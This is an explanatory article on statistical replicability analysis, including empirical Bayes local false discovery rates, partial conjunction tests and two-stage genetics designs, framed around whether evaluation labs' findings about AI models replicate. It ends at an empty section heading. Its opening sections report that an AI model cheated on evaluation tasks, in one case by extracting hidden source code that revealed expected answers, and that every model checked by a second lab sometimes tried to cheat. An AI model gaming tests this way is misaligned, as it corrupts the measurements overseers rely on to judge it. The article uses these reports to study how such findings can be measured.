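# Can empirical Bayes replicability analysis show that an AI finding has replicated across evaluation labs?

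## What separates a replicated result from a pooled one

Replicability analysis is a family of statistical methods for deciding whether an effect is present in at least two studies. Statisticians developed it largely for genetics, where one laboratory may test a million variants against a disease and some strong associations never reappear in another group of patients. Meta-analysis, or pooling, is older and far more common. It instead combines several studies into a single test, which can be strongly positive because of one study alone.

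AI research now has a version of this problem. Evaluation labs are groups that test AI models and publish the results. They include developers, government institutes, nonprofits and university teams, and sometimes two of them describe the same behaviour. The nonprofit METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated on software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests and found that every model it checked, including Sol, tried to cheat some of the time (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The question is whether METR's finding has replicated.

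Whether replication needs a statistical test depends on the finding. If the finding is only that Sol sometimes cheats, one well-documented transcript from each lab is enough. But METR also claimed that Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model it had run in the same agent software. Every model cheats in AISI's tests, but that does not confirm METR's comparison. Replicability analysis is useful for comparative claims like this one because chance can make them misleading.

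### Luck, and many chances to be lucky

Suppose a lab gives two models the same tasks and counts how often each one cheats. The null hypothesis is that both cheat at the same underlying rate, so any gap between the counts is luck. The z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, which is roughly the gap that luck alone would typically produce. The p-value is the probability of a z-score at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If only gaps in the predicted direction count, a z-score of 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a z-score of 5.2 corresponds to about 0.0000001.

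To calculate the probability that a null hypothesis is true, one needs a prior, which is a starting estimate of how common real effects are. A p-value is calculated without a prior, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance that the null hypothesis is true. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the whole batch of hypotheses.

When the lab makes many comparisons, a large share of its reported findings can be false. Suppose it makes 1,000 comparisons, of which 50 reflect real differences, and reports every result with a p-value under 0.05. About 48 of the 950 comparisons with no real difference will fall under that threshold by chance. Even if the lab also detects all 50 real differences, about 48 of its 98 reported findings, or 49%, will be false. This share is the false discovery proportion (FDP). Nobody can compute it for a real study, because that requires knowing which findings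 are false. Statisticians instead control its expected value over repetitions of the study, the false discovery rate (FDR). They usually use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which picks a p-value threshold strict enough to hold the FDR at a chosen level, such as 5%.

Schifano (2021) reports in *Paper of the Month* that Yoav Benjamini thinks science's replication problems come less from p-values than from selective inference, which means running the statistics on whichever findings turned out to look interesting. But even a lab that corrects for this perfectly has only accounted for chance in its own results, and its finding may be real there without holding anywhere else.

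### The four configurations

When two studies test one hypothesis, there are four possible states. Bogomolov and Heller (2012), in *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension*, write each state as a pair with one number per study, 1 if the effect is truly present in that study and 0 if it is absent.

| Configuration | Effect truly present in | Present in at least one study? | Replicated? |
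|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | neither study | no | no |
| (1,0) | the first study only | yes | no |
| (0,1) | the second study only | yes | no |
| (1,1) | both studies | yes | yes |

An analyst who pools the two studies tests the null hypothesis (0,0), that there is no effect in either study. Rejecting it leaves (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the effect has replicated only in (1,1). To claim replication, the analyst must reject the no-replicability null, under which the truth is (0,0), (1,0) or (0,1). Bogomolov and Heller grant that ordinary meta-analysis would be enough if analysts knew that (1,0) and (0,1) never occurred. Analysts don't know this, and either can occur when the studies differ in some aspect of their design.

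Suppose the first lab's p-value is 0.0000001 and the second lab's is 0.4. Fisher's method of pooling starts from their product, 0.00000004. If the effect were absent in both labs, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that two such numbers have a product of *k* or less would be *k*(1 − ln *k*). Here that is 0.00000004 × 18.03, or about 0.0000007, so the pooled test gives overwhelming evidence against the effect being absent in both labs.

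The second lab, though, found almost nothing, since its p-value of 0.4 corresponds to a z-score of about 0.25. The p-value for the no-replicability null is the larger of the two, so it is also 0.4, as Bogomolov and Heller explain in *Replicability Across Multiple Studies* (2022). The larger value is used because of the worst case, in which the effect in one lab is so strong that its p-value is practically zero. The result then depends on the other lab, and if the effect is absent there, its p-value will still fall below 0.05 one time in twenty. An analyst who declares replication only when both p-values are below 0.05 will therefore do so falsely at most 5% of the time. Under (0,0), where neither lab has an effect, the same rule gives a false positive only 0.25% of the time. That seems needlessly strict to anyone who is sure that the effect exists either everywhere or nowhere, but such certainty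 is hard to justify when comparing AI labs.

(The 0.4 is no proof that the effect is absent in the second lab, either. That lab may have run too few tasks to see it.)

Averaging effect sizes has the same problem. Bogomolov and Heller borrow an example from Simonsohn in which one experiment finds that people levitate nine inches on average and another finds an average of zero. The pooled average is 4.5 inches, even though the second experiment did not replicate the first.

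A (1,0) pattern can occur without anyone having made a mistake. Geneticists found more than 70 regions of the genome linked to Crohn's disease in people of European ancestry, but have confirmed only a few of them in East Asians. For one region, NOD2, a proposed explanation is that natural selection made the association specific to Europeans. The original finding was still correct for Europeans. Similarly, a behaviour that a model shows only under one lab's prompts would be real but specific to those prompts.

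The choice between the two standards changes the answer a great deal. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated 274 published claims from 164 papers and scored the outcomes in thirteen ways. When they pooled the original evidence with the new, 74.8% of papers counted as successes, compared with 49.3% when the new study had to be significant by itself and in the original direction. The pooled figure covers only 153 of the 164 papers, but the eleven missing papers are too few to explain the gap. The pooled score is higher because it counts the original result as evidence for itself, and every claim was chosen because its original result was positive.

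In 9.7% of that project's papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction, so replication should require both effects to be significant and in the same direction. The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the repeats. Under the (1,1) standard, an effect that is real in both studies counts as replicated even if it is much smaller in the second. Analysts who object to that can set a stricter standard from the start by testing for "at least five percentage points more cheating" instead of "more cheating".

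### More studies, more hypotheses

With three or more studies, an analyst can use a partial conjunction test to check whether the effect is present in at least *u* of the *n* studies. *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) notes that with *u* = 1, the least demanding case, this is ordinary meta-analysis. One valid method, which Wang and Owen (2015) generalise in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, is to discard the *u* − 1 smallest p-values and pool the rest. In an example from Bogomolov and Heller, three studies have p-values of 0.00001, 0.2 and 0.4. Pooling all three gives 0.00009, but discarding the smallest gives a p-value of 0.28 for "at least two of three", which doesn't support replication. The method can also pick up modest but consistent evidence. Three studies with p-values of 0.09, none of them significant, give 0.047 for "at least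 two of three".

Counting significant results is not a safe substitute. If one study out of ten has a real effect, large enough that the study is sure to detect it, and the other nine have none, a rule that declares replication when at least two results fall below 0.05 will be wrong 37% of the time in this case, because that is the chance that at least one of the nine does so by luck.

Many hypotheses bring the FDR back in, with a wider meaning of "false". A replication claim is false if the truth is (1,0) or (0,1), as well as (0,0), and the FDR for replication is the expected share of such claims among all the replication claims made. It is tempting to let each lab control its own FDR and then call whatever appears on both lists replicated. Bogomolov and Heller show that this can fail completely, and their extreme case is easy to put in numbers. Imagine 1,000 hypotheses, of which 500 hold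 only in the first lab and the other 500 only in the second, all with effects too strong to miss. Each lab works at an FDR of 5% and reports its 500 real effects plus about 13 flukes. But every fluke in one lab is a real effect in the other. The two lists therefore have about 26 findings in common, and all 26 are false replication claims, although each lab kept its own error rate within bounds. (Where the second study retests only findings selected from the first, as in much of genetics, the correction must allow for the selection too.)

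### Three activities that go by the name of replication

Rerunning a lab's code on the lab's own data and getting the same numbers checks the computation. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) calls this reproducibility and defines replicability as consistent results from studies that each collected their own data. Rerunning code catches real mistakes, but it can't distinguish (1,0) from (1,1) because it adds no second study. Splitting one lab's data at random into two "studies" doesn't help either, as Bogomolov and Heller point out, because both halves carry the same biases.

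A different lab can repeat the same test, with the same tasks and rules but its own runs, which *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) calls direct replication. Or it can test the same claim by another method, which is conceptual replication. A successful direct replication makes a fluke or a slip in the first lab much less likely, but if the tasks are flawed, both labs' results will share the flaw. Conceptual replication guards against that better. Bogomolov and Heller cite the case of radiation and leukaemia: high rates among radiologists might have some other cause, and so might high rates among survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but it is difficult to think of another cause that fits both groups. When a conceptual replication fails, however, it is unclear whether the original claim was wrong or the new method measured something else.

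Replicated and pooled results are less distinct than their names suggest. Tyner and colleagues hold that no replication is ever exact, and that calling a new study a replication is a theoretical commitment because it means asserting that both studies test the same claim.

"Replicability" has had opposite meanings in different fields. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery used it for reusing the original author's materials, the reverse of the National Academies' usage. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) gives definitions that suggest the association has since switched. It also found that repeating a study of a commercial language model fits neither definition well, because the model may have changed in the meantime and the published materials are often incomplete.

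### Test set, elicitation and grader

Evaluation labs that study the same model can differ in the test set (the collection of tasks or questions), the elicitation and the grader. METR's test set consists of software tasks. In AISI's, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system.

Elicitation is everything a lab does to draw out a model's behaviour, including prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators always to grade outputs by the same criteria, but to standardise prompts and settings only as far as their purpose requires. A prompt that works badly on one model gives little evidence of what that model can do. Two labs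 can therefore both follow this advice and run different tests.

The differences are large enough to reverse a comparison. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. They measured how well the ranking of models under one scaffold carries over to another, on a scale where 1 means perfectly. The figure ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across benchmarks. With the scaffolds they had, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. So a lab with one scaffold and a huge test set can get a very small p-value for "model A beats model B" while a lab with another scaffold finds no difference, or the opposite one. This is the (1,0) case, and more testing in the first lab would not reveal it.

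The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a success or a failure. METR tried to estimate Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. From the same transcripts, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts were graded as failures, over 270 hours if they were graded as successes, and 71 hours (with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were excluded. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

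AISI used a language model to check each run for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can miss cases. AISI defines cheating as any out-of-scope or forbidden action in pursuit of a shortcut, while METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The two labs' cheating rates are therefore not on the same scale. The (1,1) standard still works in this case, since it requires only that the effect be present, in the same direction, in each lab's own measurements. To test METR's comparative claim, both labs would have to compare Sol with the same rival models, each using its own tasks and grader. The claim would meet the standard only if the larger of the two p-values were small.

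## Six diabetes gene studies and the empirical Bayes method

Taking the larger of two p-values guards against the worst case, a huge effect in one study and none in the other. That case is rare in genetics, where most variants have nothing to do with the disease in any study. In *Replicability Analysis for Genome-Wide Association Studies*, Heller and Yekutieli (2014) instead used the data to estimate how common each configuration is, meaning each pattern of which studies have an effect and which don't. They then used those estimates to compute the probability that each variant's effect is not replicated.

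Heller and Yekutieli used data from genome-wide association studies of type 2 diabetes. Such studies test a very large number of single-letter DNA differences, called variants, to see whether each is more common in people with or without a disease. An earlier team had pooled eight of these studies, with 8,130 diabetes patients and 38,987 other people, all of European descent. Heller and Yekutieli got the p-values for six of the eight and looked for variants associated with diabetes in the same direction in at least two studies.

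### A model with two levels

The analysis starts from a table of z-scores, with a row for each variant and a column for each study. In each study a variant is positively associated with diabetes (1), negatively associated (−1) or not associated (0). Two studies therefore allow nine configurations instead of four, and only (1,1) and (−1,−1) count as replicated. Four studies allow 81, of which 21 belong to the no-replicability null because they contain at most one positive and at most one negative effect. (The definition is lenient in one way: a variant with a positive effect in two studies and a negative one in a third still counts as replicated.)

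The upper level of the model gives each configuration a prior probability, which is the share of variants in that configuration. The lower level describes the z-scores that each state produces in each study. If a variant has no effect, its z-score varies only by chance and follows the standard bell curve centred on zero. If it has an effect, its z-score follows some other curve, which differs between studies because a larger study gives larger z-scores for the same effect.

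Given both levels, Bayes' theorem converts a variant's z-scores into a probability for each configuration. Adding up the probabilities of the configurations in the no-replicability null gives the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that the variant has no replicated effect.

### Two studies, worked by hand

In a draft with the same title, Heller and Yekutieli (2013) set up a simple two-study model in which all real effects are positive. Of all variants, 80% have no effect in either study, 8% have an effect only in the first, 8% only in the second, and 4% in both. The z-scores of real effects follow a normal distribution centred on 3. A z-score of *z* is then exp(3*z* − 4.5) times as likely with a real effect as without one.

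Take a variant with z-scores of 5 and 0.5. The first is about 36,316 times as likely with a real effect as without, and the second only about 0.05 times as likely. Each prior, multiplied by the ratios for the studies in which that configuration has an effect, gives a weight:

- (0,0): 0.80
- (1,0): 0.08 × 36,316 = 2,905
- (0,1): 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004
- (1,1): 0.04 × 36,316 × 0.0498 = 72

Each probability in the third column of the table is the corresponding weight divided by the total, 2,978. The rest of the table repeats the calculation for a variant with two z-scores of 3, first with the same priors and then with a second set from the draft.

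| Configuration | First prior | z-scores (5, 0.5) | z-scores (3, 3) | Second prior | z-scores (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.80 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| (1,0) | 0.08 | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.23 | 0.057 |
| (0,1) | 0.08 | 0.000001 | 0.021 | 0.23 | 0.057 |
| (1,1) | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.955 | 0.04 | 0.886 |
| No replication (first three rows) | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.045 | 0.96 | 0.114 |

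For the variant with z-scores of 5 and 0.5, the probability of no association in either study is about 0.0003, so a pooled analysis would give strong evidence of an association. But the probability of no replication is about 0.98, nearly all of it from (1,0), the case of an association in the first study only.

Two moderately strong results are much stronger evidence of replication than one huge result. When both studies have z-scores of 3, the probability of no replication is only about 0.045. With the first set of priors, that probability rises to 0.65 when both z-scores are 2, even though each result is significant by the usual standard (p = 0.023). Replicated effects are rare in this model, and results of that size are not strong enough evidence to outweigh that rarity.

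In the last column, the probability of no replication rises from about 0.045 to about 0.114, although the z-scores are still (3, 3), the larger p-value is still 0.00135, and 4% of variants still have an effect in both studies. The only change is that effects confined to one study are much more common. Under the first prior, a third of the variants with an effect in the first study also have one in the second. Under the second prior only about 15% do, so a strong result in one study predicts the other less well. The probability of no association in either study falls from 0.0024 to 0.0014, so the same data now give stronger evidence of an effect in at least one study but weaker evidence that it replicated. If AI labs' prompts and graders produce many effects that exist in only one lab, two matching results from those labs are weaker evidence of replication than they would be in a field where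 labs usually agree.

### Estimating the curves and the prior

In real data the analyst knows neither the curves nor the prior and has to estimate both from the whole batch of hypotheses.

Heller and Yekutieli first estimate each study's curves. They count how many of the study's z-scores lie between −0.67 and 0.67, where half would fall by chance alone. If 48,000 out of 100,000 lie there, the estimated null fraction (the share of variants with no effect in that study) is 48,000 ÷ 50,000, or 0.96. They then fit a smooth curve to the histogram of all the z-scores, subtract the part that the null variants account for, and rescale what is left. The remainder above zero becomes the curve for positive effects, and the remainder below zero becomes the curve for negative effects.

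The prior is harder to estimate, because nobody observes a variant's configuration. Heller and Yekutieli use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which improves a guess step by step. In their free software package, repfdr, the first guess is that 90% of variants have no effect in any study and the other 10% are spread evenly over the remaining configurations, according to the package manual, *Replicability Analysis for Multiple Studies of High Dimension* (Heller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2017). Using this guess as the prior, the software computes every variant's probability of being in each configuration, as in the table. It then averages those probabilities over all the variants to get the next guess, and repeats both steps until the guesses stop changing.

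Suppose one round uses only three variants, with z-scores (5, 0.5), (3, 3) and (0, 0), and starts from the first prior in the table. Their probabilities of being in (1,1) are 0.024, 0.955 and practically zero. The average of these is the new estimate of the share of replicated effects, which rises from 4% to 33% almost entirely because of the second variant. This is the danger of using so few variants. With 100,000, no single variant could change the estimate that much.

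### The cut-off

To keep the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level *q*, Heller and Yekutieli sort the variants by local rate, lowest first, and report them in that order for as long as the average local rate so far stays at or below *q*. With *q* set to 5%, an analyst could instead report only the variants whose local rate is below 5%, but that would be stricter than necessary.

Suppose five variants have local rates of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. The running averages are 0.001, 0.006, 0.017, 0.043 and 0.074, so at *q* = 0.05 the analyst reports the first four. The fourth is included even though it has a 12% chance of being a false claim, because the 5% limit applies to the average across the list. For someone interested in one particular finding, as people usually are with a safety claim about an AI model, the relevant figure is that finding's own local rate.

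Heller and Yekutieli prove that no other rule with the same false discovery rate reports more findings on average than this kind of cut-off. They assume that the prior and the curves are known.

### What the diabetes studies showed

At *q* = 0.05, the analysis found 803 variants associated with diabetes in at least one study and 219 associated with it in the same direction in at least two of four studies. In the paper's abstract, Heller and Yekutieli attribute the 803 to "a typical meta-analysis", but according to the main text both numbers come from the empirical Bayes model, with a different null hypothesis for each. When they pooled the p-values in a more conventional way, they found 447 associated variants.

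Of the 803 associations, 584 (nearly three quarters) fell short of the replication standard. They may still be real, and may even exist in more than one of the populations studied, because the studies may have been too small to detect a second effect. The 219 that met the standard represent fewer than 219 separate discoveries, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together and one real effect therefore produces associations at a cluster of variants. The 219 fall in 16 genes and some stretches between genes.

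The findings also rank differently by evidence of replication than by evidence of association. Among the 17 leading regions, a variant in the gene KIF11 ranks fifth for association but seventh for replication, while one in KCNJ11 moves from eighth to fifth. An analyst who assumed that the most promising findings in a pooled list were also the best replicated would get some of them in the wrong order.

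For each variant, the model also gives a probability for every configuration, which is more informative than a verdict. A variant in TCF7L2, a gene with a long-established link to diabetes, had z-scores of −8.8, −4.5, −4.4 and −7.5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.98 to an effect in all four studies. A variant in NOTCH2 had z-scores of −3.4, −4.9, −0.12 and −2.8, and the model assigns a probability of 0.92 to an effect in every study except the third. These probabilities might be the most useful output for AI evaluations, because they would indicate which lab's result differs from the others.

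The estimation step assumes that z-scores in the central band come from variants with no effect, so the fitted curves for real effects have no height near zero. A z-score of −0.12 therefore counts as strong evidence that the variant has no effect, although a small study could easily produce that score for a weak but real effect. The 0 in the configuration means only that there is no effect of the kind this study could detect.

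In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) use two pairs of studies to show how an imprecise study can look like a failed replication. In the first pair, the probability that the effect exceeds a chosen threshold is 1.0 in a precise study and 0.50 in a noisy one. In the second pair, both studies are noisy, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.83. Only the second pair looks like a successful replication, yet the probability that the effect shared by the studies exceeds the threshold is almost the same for both pairs, at 0.81 and 0.80. Alongi and colleagues attribute the disagreement in the first pair to poor measurement in the noisy study.

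Alongi and colleagues also object to methods that test whether an effect is exactly zero, and this objection does apply to the diabetes model. With a big enough test set, a lab can find some difference between almost any two AI models, so saying that a difference is present in both labs would be true but trivial. Alongi and colleagues would instead report the probability that the effect exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.

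### The two studies that dropped out

Only four of the six studies contributed to the 803 and the 219. In the other two, EUROSPAN and ERGO, the estimated null fraction was 1. Nothing remains after the subtraction step in that case, so there is no curve for real effects. Heller and Yekutieli left both studies out and described how best to include them as an open question. (The null fractions in the four remaining studies ran from 0.89 to 0.98.)

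A study gets an estimate of 1 when at least half of its z-scores fall in the central band, even if some of its effects are real. Suppose an AI lab makes 1,000 independent comparisons, of which ten reflect strong, real differences. On average, 495 of the other 990 z-scores will fall in the band, but chance typically moves that number by about 16 in either direction. The number reaches 500, making the estimate 1, nearly four times in ten. The analysis then drops the lab, including its ten real findings.

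The two diabetes studies did contain useful information. Heller and Yekutieli also ran an older method on the same data, which applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to partial conjunction p-values and needs no curve for real effects. With it, they found 83 replicated variants in the four studies and 113 in all six.

An AI lab may find nothing because none of the differences that other labs report are present under its conditions. In the model, leaving out such a lab doesn't change the other probabilities, because its z-scores are equally likely whatever the other labs' configuration is. The claim that an effect is present in at least two labs also remains true if the effect is absent in a third. But reporting "two of four labs" instead of "two of five labs, and the fifth found no differences at all" omits a sign that the behaviour may depend on something about how the other labs test,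 such as their elicitation, which is often what a reader most wants to know. The problem is worse with only two labs, because dropping one leaves no replication to analyse.

An analyst who drops a lab should therefore name it next to the result. The analyst can also keep the lab in by assuming what the data could not determine. According to its manual, repfdr lets the user set the null fraction by hand, for instance at 0.99, and the 2013 draft suggests ignoring the estimated fraction and fitting the curve for real effects anyway.

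### How many of the claims are false

Heller and Yekutieli do not prove that the false discovery rate stays at or below 5% when the prior and the curves are estimated. Their evidence comes from simulations, in which they generated the data and so could count the false claims.

The first set of simulations had three studies, each with 2,000 patients and 2,000 other people, and every variant was independent of the rest. Of the variants, 90% had no effect in any study, 6% had an effect in exactly one, and 4% had a replicated effect. The second set was more realistic and imitated the inheritance patterns of three populations (people of African ancestry in the south-western United States, Utah residents of northern and western European ancestry, and Chinese people in Denver) across 415,154 variants on four chromosomes. The table gives the average FDP and number of replication claims with *q* at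 0.05. The last two columns are for the older p-value method.

| Simulated variants | Empirical Bayes: FDP | Empirical Bayes: claims | p-value method: FDP | p-value method: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, independent | 0.049 | 2,041 | 0.001 | 684 |
| 10,000, independent | 0.049 | 204 | 0.000 | 68 |
| 1,000, independent | 0.071 | 20.5 | 0.000 | 7.1 |
| 415,154, realistic dependence | 0.065 | 154 | 0.000 | 6.4 |

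The empirical Bayes method finds many more replicated effects than the p-value method. With 100,000 variants, 4,000 effects are truly replicated, and the empirical Bayes method finds about 49% of them while the p-value method finds about 17%. In the realistic simulation, the empirical Bayes method yields 154 claims of replication and the p-value method yields 6. About ten of the 154 are false, but most geneticists would probably still prefer the longer list.

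With 1,000 variants, however, the average FDP is 0.071, which is 3.5 standard errors above the target and so unlikely to be due to chance in the simulation. Individual runs also vary much more. The standard errors imply that the FDP typically differed from its average by about 0.06 with 1,000 variants and by 0.01 or less with 100,000. An analyst who tests 1,000 hypotheses with a 5% target could easily get a list in which 13% of the claims are false, and would have no way of knowing.

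The 0.065 is harder to interpret. It is less than two standard errors above 0.05. Heller and Yekutieli also had to estimate which variants truly had replicated effects in that simulation, because neighbours of a causal variant are also associated with the disease. They used a deliberately strict criterion, so some of the "false" claims may have been true. They acknowledge that the method may be slightly too liberal when neighbouring variants are dependent.

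The thousand-hypothesis row is probably the closest to AI evaluation. If two labs compare ten models on 20 behaviours, there are 45 pairs of models for each behaviour, or 900 comparisons in total. These are not independent either, because each model appears in nine pairs, and an unlucky set of runs for one model affects all nine.

A calculation in the 2013 draft shows where the extra discoveries come from. In the two-study model with the first prior, the ideal rule at a false discovery rate of 5% declares replication for 2.34% of variants. A rule that uses only the larger of the two p-values, with its threshold set to give the same false discovery rate, declares it for 2.30%. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on those p-values declares it for only 0.28%, and its actual false discovery rate is 0.22% instead of the permitted 5%. So the empirical Bayes method barely improves the ranking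 of the variants here. Nearly all the gain comes from using the prior to choose how far down the ranking to go, so an error in the estimated prior will put the cutoff in the wrong place.

### Conditions on the data

Every study has to test the same hypotheses. Two AI labs would have to test the same pairs of models for the same behaviours, although their tasks and graders may differ.

The empirical Bayes method applies the same prior over configurations to every hypothesis. That is reasonable for genetic variants, because before seeing the data nobody has much reason to single out one over another. But a batch of AI comparisons can be padded with easy ones, which can make other findings look more likely to have replicated. In the worked example with the first prior, someone could double the batch by adding comparisons that are certain to replicate, such as a large new model against a small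 old one on school mathematics. If the added effects produced z-scores like those of the other real effects, the prior for (1,1) would rise from 0.04 to 0.52. The probability of no replication for the result with z-scores of 5 and 0.5 would then fall from 0.98 to 0.61, even though that result had not changed. This can happen unintentionally, so labs should decide which comparisons belong in the batch before they see the results.

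The studies must also be independent given the configuration, meaning that chance errors in one are unrelated to chance errors in another. Genetic studies break this condition when they share participants. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies*, the 2025 paper that introduces the e-Filter method, describes this overlap as a risk with large shared biobanks.

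Finally, z-scores must follow the standard bell curve when there is no real effect. They won't if a lab understates its standard errors, for example by treating 20 near-copies of one task as 20 separate tasks. If the true standard error is 1.5 times the reported one, the chance that luck alone produces a z-score beyond 3 in either direction rises from 0.3% to 4.6%. Brill, Heller and colleagues (2017), in the user guide *repfdr*, tell users to check the fit with diagnostic plots and not to run the analysis if it is poor. They recommend the method for large settings, where there is enough data to estimate the prior well. By default, the software limits the number of histogram bins to roughly the square root of the number of z-scores, so 100 comparisons would give about ten bins from which to estimate a whole curve. With five labs and three possible states for each, there would also be 243 probabilities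 to estimate.

### What STAREG and later methods prove

Later statisticians have supplied some of the missing theory. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced *STAREG*, which applies the same idea to p-values from two studies. It uses the four configurations that ignore direction and also sorts hypotheses by local false discovery rate. Its only assumption about the shape of the curve for real effects is that smaller p-values are at least as typical of a real effect as larger ones.

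Li and colleagues tested STAREG on gene activity in mouse brains. In two samples of the olfactory bulb, it found 1,156 genes with replicated spatial patterns, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to the larger of each gene's two p-values found 559. To check the extra genes, they counted how many genes on published reference lists each method recovered. STAREG recovered 30% of a list of 2,030 marker genes, and Benjamini–Hochberg recovered 18%. But a longer list of findings will recover more of almost any reference list. About 53% of the genes STAREG found were on the marker list, compared with about 65% of those Benjamini–Hochberg found. The additional genes are less often known markers, which could mean that they are weaker, less studied or false.

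*A robust and powerful replicability analysis for high dimensional data* (Lei, Li and Cao, 2023) proves that, for this type of model, the false discovery rate is at most the chosen level in the limit, as the number of hypotheses grows without bound. This asymptotic control is not a guarantee for any particular number of hypotheses. The paper also shows that the error in the fitted distribution of p-values shrinks with the cube root of the number of hypotheses, which gives a rough idea of how many hypotheses are needed. Halving the error takes eight times as many.

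The theorem requires the p-values to be independent between the studies given the configuration, and the estimation theory also treats the hypotheses as independent of one another. Some minimum share of hypotheses must have no effect in either study. Real effects must also (almost) never produce p-values close to 1. Otherwise, the number of null hypotheses could not be estimated from the data, because several combinations of prior and curve would fit equally well. Weak effects can violate this last condition. When a real effect shifts the z-score by 3, a two-sided p-value near 1 is only about 0.01 times as likely as it would be with no effect. When the shift is 1, it is 0.61 times as likely, so a real effect is hard to tell from no effect. A lab with too few tasks has the same difficulty because its shifts are small.

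Lei and colleagues ran simulations in which neighbouring hypotheses were mildly correlated, and their method still controlled the false discovery rate. They conjecture that the theorem extends to weak dependence and state that the method is not suitable for strong dependence. They also repeated the diabetes analysis with newer and much larger studies of people of European and East Asian ancestry. On chromosome 2, at a false discovery rate of 1%, their method found 622 replicated variants and the larger-p-value method found 278. Their method alone found 280 of the 622, and 277 of those lie in regions already linked to diabetes. This is reassuring, but any variant close to a diabetes-linked one would pass the same check because of its location.

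The prior that Lei and colleagues estimated assigns 9.8% of variants to one single-population configuration, 0.03% to the other, and 0.9% to the configuration with both populations. They attribute the imbalance to the larger European sample, which can detect more. The configurations therefore reflect study size as well as biology. A well-funded AI lab and a small one would show the same pattern even if every behaviour were present in both.

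Lyu, Zhang and Cao (2024) extend the theory to strong dependence between neighbours in *Testing composite null hypotheses with high-dimensional dependent data*. They model the configurations as a chain, with each variant's state depending on the one before it, and again prove asymptotic control. This suits a chromosome, where variants lie in a row, but comparisons between AI models have no such order. The paper also mentions a "joint mirror" procedure by other statisticians, which controls the false discovery rate for any finite number of hypotheses by revealing masked p-values a few at a time. An analyst with a few hundred comparisons would want that guarantee.

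The method is also practical only for a limited number of studies, because the number of configurations doubles with each additional study, or triples if the direction of the effect counts. Li and colleagues consider STAREG feasible for about ten studies. Some users require an effect in more than two studies. *Formal Statistical Replication Analysis in Lung Cancer Genome-Wide Association Studies*, for example, uses the same kind of local false discovery rate but requires an effect in the same direction in every cohort.

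All the methods in this family treat the studies symmetrically: swapping the first and second study changes nothing, and both must supply a result for every hypothesis. The methods therefore don't fit the design that Bogomolov and Heller analyze, in which a follow-up study retests only findings selected from a primary one. Running the symmetric method on the retested findings alone would give badly wrong results. If the first lab sent on for retesting only comparisons with z-scores above 1.64, none of them would fall in the central band, the estimated null fraction for that lab would be 0, and the analysis would treat all of that lab's flukes as real effects.

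## Gene screens with a follow-up study and the two-stage test

Geneticists usually test a million or more variants in a primary study and then retest only the most promising ones in new participants. Bogomolov and Heller designed a two-stage test for this situation. Unlike the empirical Bayes method, it doesn't require estimating a prior, so it works whether geneticists retest five variants or thousands.

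One of their examples is a 2012 search by Bis and colleagues for variants that affect the size of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Bis and colleagues tested 2.5 million variants and retested only those with a primary p-value below 4 × 10⁻⁷. If no variant had any effect, about one would pass that cut-off by chance. They took a follow-up p-value below 0.01 as evidence of replication. This threshold is 0.05 divided by five, the number of variants retested.

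| Gene | Primary p-value | Follow-up p-value |
|---|---|---|
| MSRB3 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.002 |
| WIF1 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0007 |
| HRK | 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.000058 |
| DPP4 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 |
| ASTN2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.2 |

Three variants pass, but this rule corrects for multiple testing only in the follow-up study. It gives good evidence that they have an effect in the follow-up participants. Replication also requires an effect in the primary participants, and the rule doesn't correct for the fact that each variant stood out there as one of the best of 2.5 million.

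Other researchers correct for multiple testing only in the primary study. *Gut Microbiota, Inflammatory Bowel Disease and the Prioritization of Host Effector Genes* carried forward 15 findings that had passed such a correction and counted each as replicated if its follow-up p-value was below 0.05 and the effect had the same direction. If none of the 15 had any effect in the follow-up data, and the tests were independent, at least one would pass about 32% of the time. The paper calls this rule the standard convention in its field and reports the fraction that replicated so that readers can compare it with chance. Readers can use that comparison to judge the list as a whole, but not to decide which findings to believe.

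### Two thresholds

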